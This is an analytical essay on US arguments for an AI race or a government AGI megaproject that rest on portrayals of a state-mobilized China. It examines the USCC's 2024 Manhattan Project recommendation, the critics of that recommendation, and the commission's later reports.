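# Portrayals of a State-Mobilized China in Arguments for a US AI Race or Megaproject

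## What the claim about China says

American debate about artificial intelligence (AI) often relies on a portrayal of China as a one-party state that has put its ministries, money and companies behind a single push to build AI as capable as people. Those who see China this way tend to argue that the United States must move faster, or that the government should pay for the work itself. In November 2024, the *2024 Report to Congress* from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created to advise it on China, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI).

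Many people who study Chinese technology policy answer that China has no such program. In early 2025 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, staged a written debate between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic" and decided that the Skeptic had the better case, finding "no moonshot AGI project, no centralized push." The Wire China, a business magazine, also published the judgment that there was no sign of a major investment like the Manhattan Project. Such judgments can become outdated within months, but in September 2026 *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) still described Chinese officials as preoccupied with adoption and control, and America with reaching superintelligence first.

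Specialists do not all agree on how much priority China gives AGI. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, an analysis from October 2025, calls AGI a top-priority project of the Communist Party's planners. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) grant that China is ahead in spreading AI through its society but deny that it has lost interest in AGI. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it comes from people meaning different things by "AGI" and "a national effort."

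The comparison with the Manhattan Project is a strong claim. The US Army ran this secret program, which built the first atomic bombs, from 1942 until after the Second World War. It had one goal, a single chain of command, and priority access to scarce materials and scientists. At its peak, it employed more than 100,000 people.

### AGI, frontier models and open weights

AGI here means AI that matches or exceeds people across all or nearly all cognitive tasks, but definitions vary. The 2026 Brookings commentary *China is running multiple AI races* sets the lower standard of "most cognitive tasks." The USCC's definition combines two standards. It describes systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task." Many writers would call the second superintelligence. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba,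 has described AGI as performing more than 80 percent of human capabilities, which is lower than both of the USCC's standards.

Whether anyone in China is pursuing AGI can depend on how AGI is defined. The LessWrong writer jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, had the impression that Chinese AI companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. If that is right, they are pursuing AGI as Brookings defines it, but not what the USCC described in the second half of its sentence. The usual Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean "general-purpose AI," software that handles many tasks instead of one. An official who endorses it may therefore mean a machine that outthinks people or only a good chatbot.

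A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. VandeHei reports that experts roughly agree the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by about half a year, with the warning that nobody has a solid way to measure the gap.

The developer of an open-weight model releases its parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that the model acquires in training and that determine its behavior. Anyone can then download, run and modify the model, subject to its license. One example is Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that the Beijing start-up Moonshot released in 2026. People often call such models "open source," although the developer may keep the training data and code private. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, as Brookings notes, while most of the top American ones are closed, meaning that customers pay for access but cannot download the model.

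### The whole-nation system

People who believe China is driving toward AGI can point to the Chinese leadership's own language of mobilization. The "whole-nation system" (*juguo tizhi*) is the Chinese term for concentrating state, scientific and industrial resources on one national goal. Its model is the program that Chinese officials still celebrate as "two bombs, one satellite." Gao (2024), in *China's 'Two Bombs and One Satellite' legacy fuels nuclear, space advancement*, a piece for the state broadcaster CGTN, explains that the two "bombs" were an atomic bomb and a long-range missile. China built both, along with the satellite, between the 1960s and the early 1970s.

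Cheung (2025), in *China’s Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development*, describes how it worked. China in the 1950s was poor and had only a rudimentary scientific base, so its leaders funded very few projects, mostly for nuclear deterrence. From 1962, a Central Special Commission at the top of the party oversaw them all and could draw on people, materials and institutions across the country. Jiang (2025), in *Practice, characteristics, and implications of national science and technology system*, an admiring account by an author at a Chinese nuclear plant, describes five "front armies" that did the work in the sister program that built China's nuclear submarine: the industrial ministries, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the universities, the defense research institutes and local bodies. This system does resemble the Manhattan Project, which also had few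 goals, a single command and first claim on the country's resources.

Deng Xiaoping, who led China after Mao, turned to economic growth and let the system shrink. Xi Jinping brought it back. In 2016 Xi told the country's leading scientists that socialism's ability to concentrate effort on big things was a "magic weapon." Since 2019 party documents have called for a "new-style" whole-nation system, and in 2023 the leadership set up a Central Science and Technology Commission to oversee it. (Translators have rendered the same Chinese phrase as "new national system," "new whole state system" and "new structure for leveraging national capabilities," so an English reader can meet it several times without recognizing it.)

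The "new national system" differs from the old one mostly in its use of the market. *How Xi's 'New National System' Centralizes Innovation to Counter Tech Containment* (Johnson) explains that party texts now pair political mobilization with market incentives and count private firms among the "social resources" the party intends to align with its goals. *Whole-of-Nation Innovation* (Groenewegen-Lau, 2024) compares the system to China's Olympic program, in which many local contests lead to a national selection and the state leaves daily management to trusted partners.

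It is doubtful that the revived system concentrates effort on a few priorities. Groenewegen-Lau found no public evidence that Beijing has a shortlist of top priorities. Three scholars who tried to reconstruct one arrived at around 50 technologies, far too many for a crash program. Cheung takes the state's capacity more seriously and points to two dozen national research consortia under state-owned enterprises. But the fields on Cheung's list range from industrial software and computing networks to carbon capture, and the only project the authorities have announced from the new commission concerns minerals deep underground. The commission has approved other projects without naming them, so the public record is too incomplete to show how concentrated the system is.

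Xi has called for full use of the whole-nation system in AI, according to CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), a translation of the official summary of an April 2025 leadership meeting. In the same summary, he also asks for AI that is "strongly oriented toward applications" and for an innovation system "led by enterprises." In Webster and Loke's *Forum*, a set of specialists' comments on the meeting, Kristy Loke took this to mean that the market would deliver the results with government support, but without "handpicked AGI champions."

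The official "megaproject" label has also meant rather little before. Beijing added AI to its list of science and technology megaprojects in 2017, but according to the Skeptic in ChinaTalk's debate, the project totaled $300 million, spread across dozens of small research efforts.

### Who the Chinese actors are

"China" in these arguments refers to many organizations. The central ones are the party leadership and several ministries. The Ministry of Science and Technology manages the whole-nation system and much research funding, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees manufacturing and its modernization, the National Development and Reform Commission handles economic planning, and the Cyberspace Administration decides which chatbots can be released to the public. Provinces and cities run their own AI programs, and *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) describes how they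 compete for talent and investment. The platform companies are Alibaba, which sells cloud computing and makes the Qwen models; ByteDance, which created TikTok and makes the Doubao assistant; and Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat. The start-ups are DeepSeek, which came out of a hedge fund; Moonshot, which makes Kimi; and Zhipu, which came out of Tsinghua University. Huawei designs the leading domestic AI chips.

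China also has state-backed AI institutes. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) opened in 2020 with support from the city of Beijing and two central ministries, and its explicit task is to build "general intelligent agents." The Beijing Academy of AI, a separate nonprofit laboratory founded in 2018, also has city and ministry support. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes a project in Wuhan in which Huawei, a local development zone and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences work together on AI that learns by interacting with its surroundings, as another route to AGI.

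These groups overlap. Zhipu, for example, has taken money from Alibaba, Tencent and, in 2025, several state-led funds. State connections are therefore easy to find almost anywhere in the sector, but it is much harder to say what they amount to.

### Ambition, influence and mobilization

The mobilization claim is that the Chinese state is running a coordinated national effort to build AGI. People who argue about China's national AI effort often conflate this with two other claims, that the state wants China to lead in AI and that it influences AI companies.

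China's ambition to lead in AI is not in serious dispute. In 2017 the government set the goal of making China the world's primary center of AI innovation by 2030, and in April 2025 Xi spoke of winning "superiority" in the field. An article in the policy journal American Affairs calls Beijing's desire for international leadership in AI "beyond dispute," but complains that Americans judge the contest by their own measures, such as timelines to AGI. A government that strongly wants to lead in AI may be thinking of factories and exports rather than AGI.

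There is little doubt that the Chinese government influences the country's AI companies. Yu translates the official slogan as "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show." Baidu, the search company, showed a chatbot in March 2023 and then waited months for a license to offer it to the general public. Yu also describes procurement mandates, tax breaks and informal guidance that steer data centers with state ties away from Nvidia, the American chip designer, and toward Huawei and other domestic suppliers.

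Mobilization also requires that the goal be AGI, not AI in general, and that someone in the state coordinate the work. This means deciding who does what and moving chips, money and researchers to them from other uses, as the Central Special Commission did for the bomb. A company's own ambition is not enough. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said "Our destination is AGI," but as of early 2025 all of DeepSeek's money came from its parent hedge fund. State media can make it harder to tell whether the state is directing a company. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu 2026), an article in the party newspaper *Global Times*, presents Kimi K3 as a member of the "China team." An American reader might take that as an admission of central direction, but the newspaper could as easily be claiming a private company's success for the nation.

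Beijing's treatment of Nvidia's H200, an advanced AI chip, suggests that the Chinese state wants China to lead and has real power over AI companies, but not that it is rushing to reach AGI. Chinese developers are short of computing power, largely because of American export controls. When Washington relaxed the controls on the H200, Beijing limited imports to favor domestic chipmakers, according to Brookings. It accepted a continued shortage in order to build an industry that depends on no one, and it could do so because it decides which chips AI companies may buy. A government in a hurry to reach AGI would presumably have let its best laboratories have the chips. A patient government could accept the delay in return for a supply that Washington cannot cut off, so the import limits are consistent with a long-range AGI plan, but they aren't evidence of one.

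The Jamestown Foundation would object that these distinctions are too sharp. It describes frontier research and everyday deployment as "two inseparable pillars" of one state-directed project in which institutes, laboratories and firms act in concert, and it says explicitly that the project is no "quixotic moonshot." This is a considered version of the mobilization claim, but it describes something much looser than the Manhattan Project. It is also hard to test. If putting AI agents into factories and government offices counts as progress toward AGI, nearly any Chinese AI policy would confirm the claim. ChinaTalk, by contrast, said it would change its mind if the government or major investors were "radically centralizing resources" and their public tone changed to match.

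## How the argument runs from a mobilized China to a US race

Americans who call for an AI race with China seldom write out their reasoning in steps. Senator Jim Banks of Indiana gave about the shortest version at a Breitbart News event in March 2026. If the Chinese win, Banks said, "they'll seize the moment and dominate us," as the senator's office reported in *Exclusive* (2026). In full, the argument has five premises:

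1. The Chinese state aims at AGI.
2. It can coordinate China's companies to that end.
3. It commands enough money and computing power.
4. Whoever leads at the frontier gains a decisive advantage, a lead large and lasting enough to dominate rivals.
5. Only a race posture or a government megaproject can secure that lead for the United States.

A race posture is a policy of putting speed and the lead over a rival ahead of other aims, whether or not the government builds anything itself. A megaproject is a very large government-led program with its own funds and legal priority. The argument's conclusion is that the United States should adopt a race posture or fund a megaproject to reach AGI before China does. The USCC chose the megaproject; its top recommendation, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk, was a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

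Only premises 1 to 3 are about China. Premise 4 is about how the technology behaves and premise 5 is about American policy, so evidence about China cannot establish either. Premise 2 is also weaker than the mobilization claim, because it concerns what the Chinese state can do rather than what it is already doing.

Together, the five premises do not quite yield the conclusion. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reconstructs the case for racing in order to attack it. Two of the four assumptions it lists are missing from the five premises: that AGI is feasible soon, and that a nation's security depends on who gets it. Most people in this debate would grant the second, at least where the alternative is an authoritarian rival. The first matters more than it seems to, because if AGI were thirty years away, a crash program today might well build the wrong thing.

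### How much each premise has to carry

Supporters' evidence for premises 1 and 2 is often about technology in general. In Roll Call's *To beat China, America needs a full-scale innovation strategy* (2025), two former senators describe China under Xi as "maniacally focused on winning this tech race," but the race they mean includes quantum computing, semiconductors and clean energy as well as AI. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Beijing "uses all the tools of state power" to tilt competition toward its own companies. Favoring those companies is easier than getting them to work together, because a ministry can shut out a foreign supplier without deciding which Chinese laboratory should have the most chips.

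Premise 3 can fail in two ways. If China has too little computing power, it is no threat, and if it has far more than the United States, it would win whatever Washington did. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, told a House committee in April 2026 that if everything came down to computing power and the race to AGI, the United States "would hold the decisive advantage." If he is right, American companies may already be securing the lead on their own, which would make premise 5 doubtful.

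Premise 4 has the most elaborate reasoning behind it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this reasoning the "dominance doctrine" and divides it into three steps. First, AI systems at some point do most of the work of AI research, a process called recursive self-improvement. Progress then depends on how good a developer's existing systems are, so a small lead grows until nobody can close it. Second, the leader uses the same research ability to develop weapons, such as coordinated drone swarms, defenses that can stop nuclear missiles, or cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate. Third, it can easily disarm its rivals and shut down their AI programs.

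Each step could fail. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that the leap in military power must be very fast, since other states could keep pace with a gradual one, and that it must defeat nuclear deterrence. Without both, being first is an ordinary advantage of the kind countries have always sought. They add that wanting a general technological lead over China, which they took to be the dominant view in Washington in late 2024, does not commit anyone to racing for superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum go further and say that a contest without a decisive prize is not a race, because a race has a finish ("there is no GDP race").

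Premise 5 depends on the word "only." Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'* relays a report on a 2025 policy paper by Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and two co-authors. The three take the Chinese threat seriously and think superintelligence would be enormously powerful. For those reasons, they oppose an American crash program, which they expect China to attack before it could succeed. So someone can accept all the alarming claims about China and the technology and still reject the megaproject.

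### Four versions of the claim about China

The boldest version of the argument claims that China is mobilized now. It requires all five premises to be true now and the state to be using its power to coordinate. The headline of The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) comes close to this claim, but the lessons the article describes are "talent and steady research funding." A country can have both without unified command or a single goal, and the United States had both for most of the Cold War.

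Others say that China will mobilize once its leaders see what AGI means. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose essay on the subject had many readers in Washington, wrote of what would follow "if and when the CCP mobilizes in the race to AGI," a line that Amadori and colleagues quote. In this version, premise 1 is a forecast, and premises 2 and 3 describe powers that the state holds in reserve. Premise 4 requires both that a decisive advantage be available and that Beijing come to believe it is. The argument also depends on timing, because if China mobilizes too late, it cannot catch up whether or not the US races.

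This forecast is much harder to refute than the claim about the present. The Wire China reported in September 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent. That is strong evidence against the claim that China is already racing, but it is also what one would expect if China had not yet recognized AGI's importance. Better evidence against the forecast would be that Chinese leaders had understood the case for a decisive advantage and rejected it, or had tried and failed to pool the sector's resources. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's reconstruction of the race argument requires only that some rival "is also racing to AGI or is likely to race in the future." A supporter who concedes that China is not racing now can therefore reach the same conclusion by arguing that it is likely to race later.

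Another argument is that China need not mobilize because it can follow fast and copy. This version doesn't need premises 1 and 2, and it needs only a modest form of premise 3, since a follower spends less than a pioneer. A company can train its model on the answers of a better one (distillation), and a government can steal a model outright. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which only the highest level would stop a well-resourced state, and they put leading AI companies at the second or third. Smuggled chips also help. Rosen (2026), in *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up*, reports attending a House hearing entitled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge," where they came up. American Affairs raises a commercial version of the worry, arguing that China became a peer of the United States by selling good-enough products at very low prices and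 could do the same with AI.

This version undercuts premise 4. If a rival can reproduce the best American model within months, leading at the frontier does not give a lasting advantage. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, published a form of this objection, which holds that AI knowledge is "leaky" and spreads quickly. Gwern, in *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, asks supporters of a race what they would do with a lead of a year or two. The writer Dan Wang, quoted by the Lowy Institute, expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely if American ones achieve superintelligence, and notes that the United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb.

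A supporter can answer that a lead of a few months would be enough, because recursive self-improvement would make it unbeatable. This is a serious reply, but it works only if the copying stops just as the leader pulls away. A government that believed this argument would care at least as much about securing its laboratories as about speeding them up, since the fear of copying is a better reason for security than for haste.

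In the last version of the argument, proponents concede that the evidence is unclear but say that prudence requires assuming the worst. Senator Dave McCormick of Pennsylvania said in July 2026 that "even amid uncertainty," the country must recognize "that we cannot afford to lose." His office published the remarks in *Senator McCormick Unveils Vision for American AI Leadership in Major Address* (2026). Members of the USCC have made a similar argument.

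A prudential argument for racing requires only that premises 1 to 3 be likely enough to worry about. Suppose *p* is the chance that China reaches AGI first if the United States does not change course, and *q* is the chance if the United States races. If *L* is the harm of losing and *C* is the cost of racing, racing makes sense when (*p* − *q*) × *L* is greater than *C*. When *L* is close to infinite, even a tiny difference between *p* and *q* is enough to justify racing, so evidence about Chinese policy hardly affects the conclusion.

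The argument therefore depends almost entirely on premise 4, because *L* is only that large if the winner's advantage is decisive. The calculation also assumes that *C* is modest and that racing lowers China's chances. Critics dispute both assumptions because a hurried program might lose control of what it built or start a war, and it might push Beijing into a race it would otherwise have skipped. Someone told to assume the worst would have to choose among several worst cases, and not all of them are reasons to race.

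### What a fragmented China would change

The usual reply to the race argument is that China is fragmented. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a debate between a Believer and a Skeptic, ends with the complaint that talk of China racing "assumes a monolith where none exists." Some start-up founders dream of AGI, officials want practical results, and investors waver between the two.

If that is accurate, the people who most want AGI are not running the Chinese state and nobody is coordinating them, which nearly refutes the claim that China is mobilized now. Transformer's 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* adds that the Chinese government has made no concerted move to centralize computing power, which a serious state-led effort would need. A secret program could still exist, but anyone who claims that it does would have to explain where it gets its chips.

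The forecast that China will mobilize later is easier to defend. American nuclear research was scattered among universities before the Manhattan Project consolidated it, so fragmentation today is weak evidence that a determined government couldn't mobilize later. It does affect how long mobilizing would take. ChinaTalk's Skeptic describes Chinese AI chips as spread thinly across small clusters, many of them underused. Beijing would have to take those chips from their current owners or build new data centers, and either would give Washington some warning.

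Fragmentation does little to weaken the claim that China can follow and copy. A dozen companies trying separately to match the best American model may do better than one ministry, since only one of them has to succeed, and if it releases an open-weight model, the others can use it the same day. ChinaTalk said its debate was about intent, not capability, and set aside whether China could reach AGI through innovation or espionage. The Skeptic's victory therefore doesn't rule out China catching up this way. But a supporter of the race argument who relies on this possibility is now arguing from leaks and imitation and no longer from a state-mobilized China.

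In the prudential argument, evidence that the rival is disorganized should lower *p*. How much that matters depends on whether the person making the calculation treats *L* as finite.

### One picture, several policies

Alarm about China is widespread in American politics. Fortune (2026) reported that it came up in nearly every session of the Hill and Valley Forum, a March 2026 meeting of technology executives and lawmakers in Washington. There is far less agreement on how to respond.

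Some advocates want a federal project. At a 2025 Council on Foreign Relations event, *A New Vision for America's National Security*, Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan recalled that the country won its last such race "by setting up the Manhattan Project" and asked for the same level of ambition. The Trump administration's Genesis Mission, which applies AI to scientific research, is a looser federal effort. *US pushes AI science race against China* (2026), a news report on a House hearing, puts the commitments at over $5 billion from more than 15 agencies, including those for agriculture and health. That money is spread too widely for the mission to count as a Manhattan Project, but Republicans at the hearing defended it as a way to stay ahead of China.

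Others want private companies to build faster. McCormick's address called for the energy and infrastructure to outcompete China, and the White House has ordered quicker federal permits for data centers. Babin (2026), a Republican congressman, argues in *Trump sees the China threat* that the race depends on "smart policy, not government control." Later that month, the committee he chairs heard the case for the Genesis Mission, and he warned there that the Chinese Communist Party had made AI a national priority.

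Advocates of lighter regulation cite the same rivalry. According to MeriTalk, the administration promised in its 2025 AI plan to remove "onerous" federal rules. Lawfare quotes a technology lobbyist who wanted to stop states from passing their own AI laws because a "fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down."

Another school wants the United States to dominate through exports. The White House says on its *AI Action Plan* page that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set the global standards," and the plan offers allies a full package of American hardware, models and software. The plan warns, in a passage that PYMNTS quotes, that foreign countries will "turn to our rivals" if the United States fails to meet their demand. This changes premise 4, because the winner is now the country whose technology is most widely used, which may not be the country with the most advanced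 model. The case for exports does not depend on AGI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction," according to Transformer. Beall (2025), in testimony to the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, likewise treated the contest for commercial dominance as a separate race.

The picture of a state-mobilized China also appears in arguments for chip export controls. In *JUST IN* (2026), an article on Senator Banks's website, Representative Brian Mast concedes that China gains from fusing its civilian and military industries but argues that America can stay ahead by withholding its best chips.

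Some of these policies can coexist, but others conflict. A megaproject that guarded a decisive lead would keep its models secret. However, the Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reported that in November 2026 two House Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, asked the president to give American developers of open-weight models access to federal computing so that they could compete with Chinese ones. Moolenaar had also chaired the April hearing on the theft of America's AI edge. Guarding a lead and supporting open models are compatible only if the open models stay safely behind the frontier, in which case they do nothing to help win a race to AGI.

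The disagreement over regulation is sharper. Slotkin also wants an updated version of the Atomic Energy Commission, through which government and industry worked out rules for civilian nuclear power. The lobbyist quoted in Lawfare invokes the same race to oppose regulation. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer. People can agree about a threat and still disagree about the remedy. Whether the United States should respond to a state-directed rival by becoming more or less like it depends on what one thinks makes innovation fast, which a description of China cannot settle.

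## The congressional commission that asked for a Manhattan Project

Congress set up the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in 2000 to report each year on how trade with China affects American security. The commission can only make recommendations. Its 2024 report, which all 12 members voted to approve, listed an AGI program first among 32 recommendations. The same report assesses Chinese AI, so readers can check how well the assessment supports the recommendation.

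### What the program would have involved

In a recommendation only a few lines long, the commission asks Congress to fund a race to AGI, defines AGI using the two-part definition described earlier, and names two ways to achieve it.

One of the commission's recommendations is to give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority," with money for leading AI, cloud and data center companies. Congress usually funds agencies a year at a time, so a company deciding whether to build a data center can't rely on the government to remain a customer. Multiyear authority would let an agency promise to keep buying. The commission named no sum, no deadline and no agency to run the program.

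The other is a "DX" rating for "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem." The Defense Priorities and Allocations System lets the federal government put its own orders ahead of those of private customers. DX is the higher of the system's two ratings, so a supplier must fill a DX order before its other orders. In *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered* (2024), Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, writes that the government would be first in line for every AI chip that Nvidia sells, for the chips already running in American data centers, and for industrial electrical transformers. It could not seize private property, but Ball thinks the arrangement comes close to "command-and-control powers" over whatever the program needed.

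Contractors pass a priority rating on to their own suppliers, so the AI companies that won contracts would get their chips before their competitors. The national race to AGI might therefore slow down companies left out of the program.

### What the same report says about Chinese AI

The commission analyzes AI in the third chapter of its report, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (USCC, 2024), which portrays an ambitious and heavily involved state. The chapter cites an estimate from the research firm Rhodium Group that government-related sources provide about 60 percent of the financing in China's science and technology system, counting tax breaks and off-budget money. It also says that Xi has tightened the party's control over research and wants China to stop depending on foreign technology.

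The commission judged China's AI effort a "mixed success" overall. In late 2024 it found that the United States led in AI models, total computing power and cloud services, and that the United States and like-minded countries led in advanced chips. It cited an estimate that Chinese firms were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips, and doubted that China could catch up at scale on its own with current technology. It also listed "inefficiencies inherent in its state-directed innovation system" as one of China's handicaps, along with a weak economy and American export controls.

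The commission included one caveat that supports the hawks, which is that national security uses probably need only a fraction of the computing power the commercial market needs. China could therefore be short of chips overall and still have enough for its army and intelligence services. That is a good reason to worry about military AI, but it gives little support to hawkish arguments about AGI, which most developers expect to need enormous amounts of computing power.

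The phrase closest to the mobilization claim is that China is pursuing "numerous government-led and ostensibly private efforts" to develop advanced models. "Ostensibly" suggests that the private companies are not really private, in which case more of the sector effectively belongs to the state than formal ownership indicates. But the phrase leaves open who directs these efforts and for what purpose, and "numerous" efforts are hard to reconcile with a single coordinated one.

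Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, went much further when the report came out, telling Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" (quoted in the journalist Garrison Lovely's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, 2024). The report's analysis supports the claims that China wants to lead in AI and that the state influences its AI companies, but this is not enough to show that China is racing to AGI. Even the recommendation does not include that claim, and it mentions a race only when it calls for the United States to race to AGI.

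Helberg was right if "China" meant only a few ambitious companies. Some Chinese companies were trying to build AGI, and DeepSeek's founder had said so. But the United States was already racing in the same sense, so Helberg's statement, read this way, gives no reason for a government program.

### Kuiken's case for assuming the worst

Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea to the others, gave a better argument in a February 2025 interview with Axios. He had told his colleagues to "assume that at any time we are going to be surprised" by how advanced China was, and not to count on the intelligence agencies to tell them if China pulled ahead. He said everyone in the field seemed to be heading toward AGI, and he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese government.

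Kuiken offered no evidence of a Chinese program, but his argument is one of prudence and doesn't require any. It has some force, because intelligence agencies miss things and a government that waits for proof may learn the truth too late to act. DeepSeek's progress had also just surprised many Americans, and Axios asked whether it had made the commissioners feel more urgency. Randall Schriver, then the commission's vice chair, answered that the timing was "really quite helpful" because the new administration was considering tighter export controls.

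DeepSeek is an awkward example, though, because Americans had underestimated a company rather than failed to detect a secret state project. A hedge fund financed DeepSeek, which published its models for anyone to download.

The larger trouble with Kuiken's argument is that it supports a race even if the agencies find no Chinese AGI program, because they might have missed one. Elsewhere in the same report, the commission responded to uncertainty more usefully. In its tenth key recommendation, it asks for a classified study, within 180 days, of how well the agencies can detect signs that China is preparing for war, such as growing fuel stockpiles or factories switching to military production. It doesn't ask for a similar study of Chinese work on AGI in any of its ten key recommendations. Research is harder to observe than oil tanks, but a crash program would need large data centers and many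 chips. Looking for them would have required few resources and could have gone on while Congress debated the proposed US program.

Kuiken was also less cautious about the technology than about China. When Axios asked about the danger of people losing control of AGI, he agreed that there were "definitely risks along the way" and said the country would have to confront them. His position implies that the United States should act now on the chance of a Chinese surprise but deal with risks from its own AI as they arise. He did not argue in the interview that the Chinese danger was nearer or more likely, which could have justified that order of priorities.

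Kuiken made the program sound more modest. He said it would have to work through contracts with AI companies and that the commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch." He described the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program as contracts with industry too. Contractors did do much of the work on both, but the Army ran the Manhattan Project under a single command, and Kuiken didn't say who would command the AI program.

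### Lovely's and Ball's objections

Lovely searched the 793-page report for evidence behind Helberg's statement. He found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in the passages that recommend racing to build it. Ball found no mention outside the recommendation, which fits Lovely's count because the report prints the recommendation more than once. Lovely leaves open the possibility that China is racing, but he asks why the report left out solid evidence if the commissioners had any. He compares the episode to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American officials and politicians warned of a nonexistent Soviet lead in missiles.

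The best reply is that some of the evidence may be secret. The commissioners received classified briefings, and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission says in its letter to Congress that it puts some of its findings in a classified annex. Outsiders can't know whether that annex deals with AGI, so Lovely's search shows only that the public case lacks evidence. Kuiken's interview makes it less likely that the secret case was strong, because a commissioner who had seen proof of a Chinese program would not have needed to ask colleagues to assume a surprise. This is only an inference, since Kuiken could not have discussed classified findings with a reporter.

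Lovely also calls the definition of AGI incoherent. He says that, as written, it isn't clear what achieving it would mean, because the system might have to equal people or surpass the best of them. A defender could answer that meeting the stricter requirement is enough, because a system that beats the sharpest minds at every task is also as good as people in every domain. But the program's goal would then be superintelligence, and Helberg would need evidence that China was racing to build that.

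The report also makes technical mistakes. It refers to "ChatGPT-3," a product that never existed, and calls OpenAI "a closed model" when it is a company. These mistakes do little damage to the analysis of chips and data centers, which relies on outside specialists and cites them throughout, but they weaken the recommendation more. The report gives no argument for the recommendation that readers could check, so they have to trust the judgment of the people who wrote it.

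Ball, who thinks the commission is well respected in Washington, suspected that someone had inserted the recommendation late to test the public's reaction. He based this partly on the odd prose, especially the phrase "usurp the sharpest human minds." (The version on the commission's website has "surpass.") Kuiken's account partly supports Ball, because the idea did come from an individual member. But Kuiken says he put it to the other commissioners, and all of them approved the report, so they almost certainly knew about its first recommendation.

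Ball mainly objected that the commission had proposed a project that might cost hundreds of billions of dollars without asking basic questions, such as whether AGI would give a decisive military advantage. He thought many of the military uses in the report, such as autonomous drones and better target recognition, were unlikely to depend on large general-purpose models. AGI might matter to armies as electricity does, by supporting everything they do, and few people would propose a Manhattan Project for electricity. He also doubted that the United States would win a race between government-run programs. He quoted the chip analyst Dylan Patel, who thought China could build a gigawatt data center in about six months and fill it with all the Nvidia chips it was importing, but had not yet tried to centralize them. By starting a megaproject, the United States might be challenging China to the kind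 of contest that best suits the Chinese government.

Ball also asked who would lead the program, whether the top AI companies would have to merge, whether their many foreign employees could take part, and whether the military would ever release the result to the public.

The commission's defenders can fairly say that an advisory body sets a direction and leaves such details to Congress and the agencies. Kuiken said nearly as much. This answers the practical questions but not the one about military advantage, on which the case for having any program depends. The report asserts that a lead in key technologies will tip the balance of power, particularly where being first matters most. It needed to show that AGI is such a technology, and Ball found no attempt to do so. Gwern's related question, what the United States would do after winning, appears in a comment that Lovely added to the end of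 his article.

### The reports of 2025 and 2026

A year later, USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) made ten key recommendations, and the nine public ones no longer included an AGI program. The other, second on the list, is a single sentence referring readers to a classified annex for a recommendation on "advanced technology competition," which may or may not include the AGI program.

The commission's top recommendation was a new agency that would combine the government's scattered offices for export controls and sanctions. Leland Miller, a commissioner, told reporters that agencies had "operated separately" and that security priorities should be more than an extra item in trade talks, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). The commission also wanted American companies to rent the most powerful exportable AI chips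 to Chinese customers over the cloud instead of selling them. The companies would have to check who the customers were and report suspicious use. These rules would be tighter but would still give Chinese developers lawful access to good chips, which makes more sense in a long rivalry than in a race for a decisive advantage.

The commission shifted its language of racing to quantum computing. It asked for a "Quantum First" national goal by 2030 and wrote that it "presumes that China is actively racing" to build quantum computers that can break codes and is probably hiding its most advanced work. This is Kuiken's reasoning again, but the commission made a better case for it. It called its premise a presumption, and it explained what the winner would gain, the ability to break encryption that much of the world's communication relies on. It also stated that China "has mobilized state-scale investment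 and industrial coordination" in the field. In its published priorities, the commission thus made an explicit mobilization claim about quantum technology but not about AGI.

By 2026 the commission was paying more attention to how widely Chinese AI spreads. In March it published *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper on open models and industrial adoption. The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) followed in November. Its eighth chapter, "Silicon to Sovereignty," is the first part of an account of how China is trying to control the whole AI "stack," the layers that AI depends on, from chips through the software that runs them to the models themselves. In 2024 the USCC had covered this theme only briefly, in a text box on Huawei's attempt to build its own chips, programming tools and AI framework so that Chinese developers could do without Nvidia.

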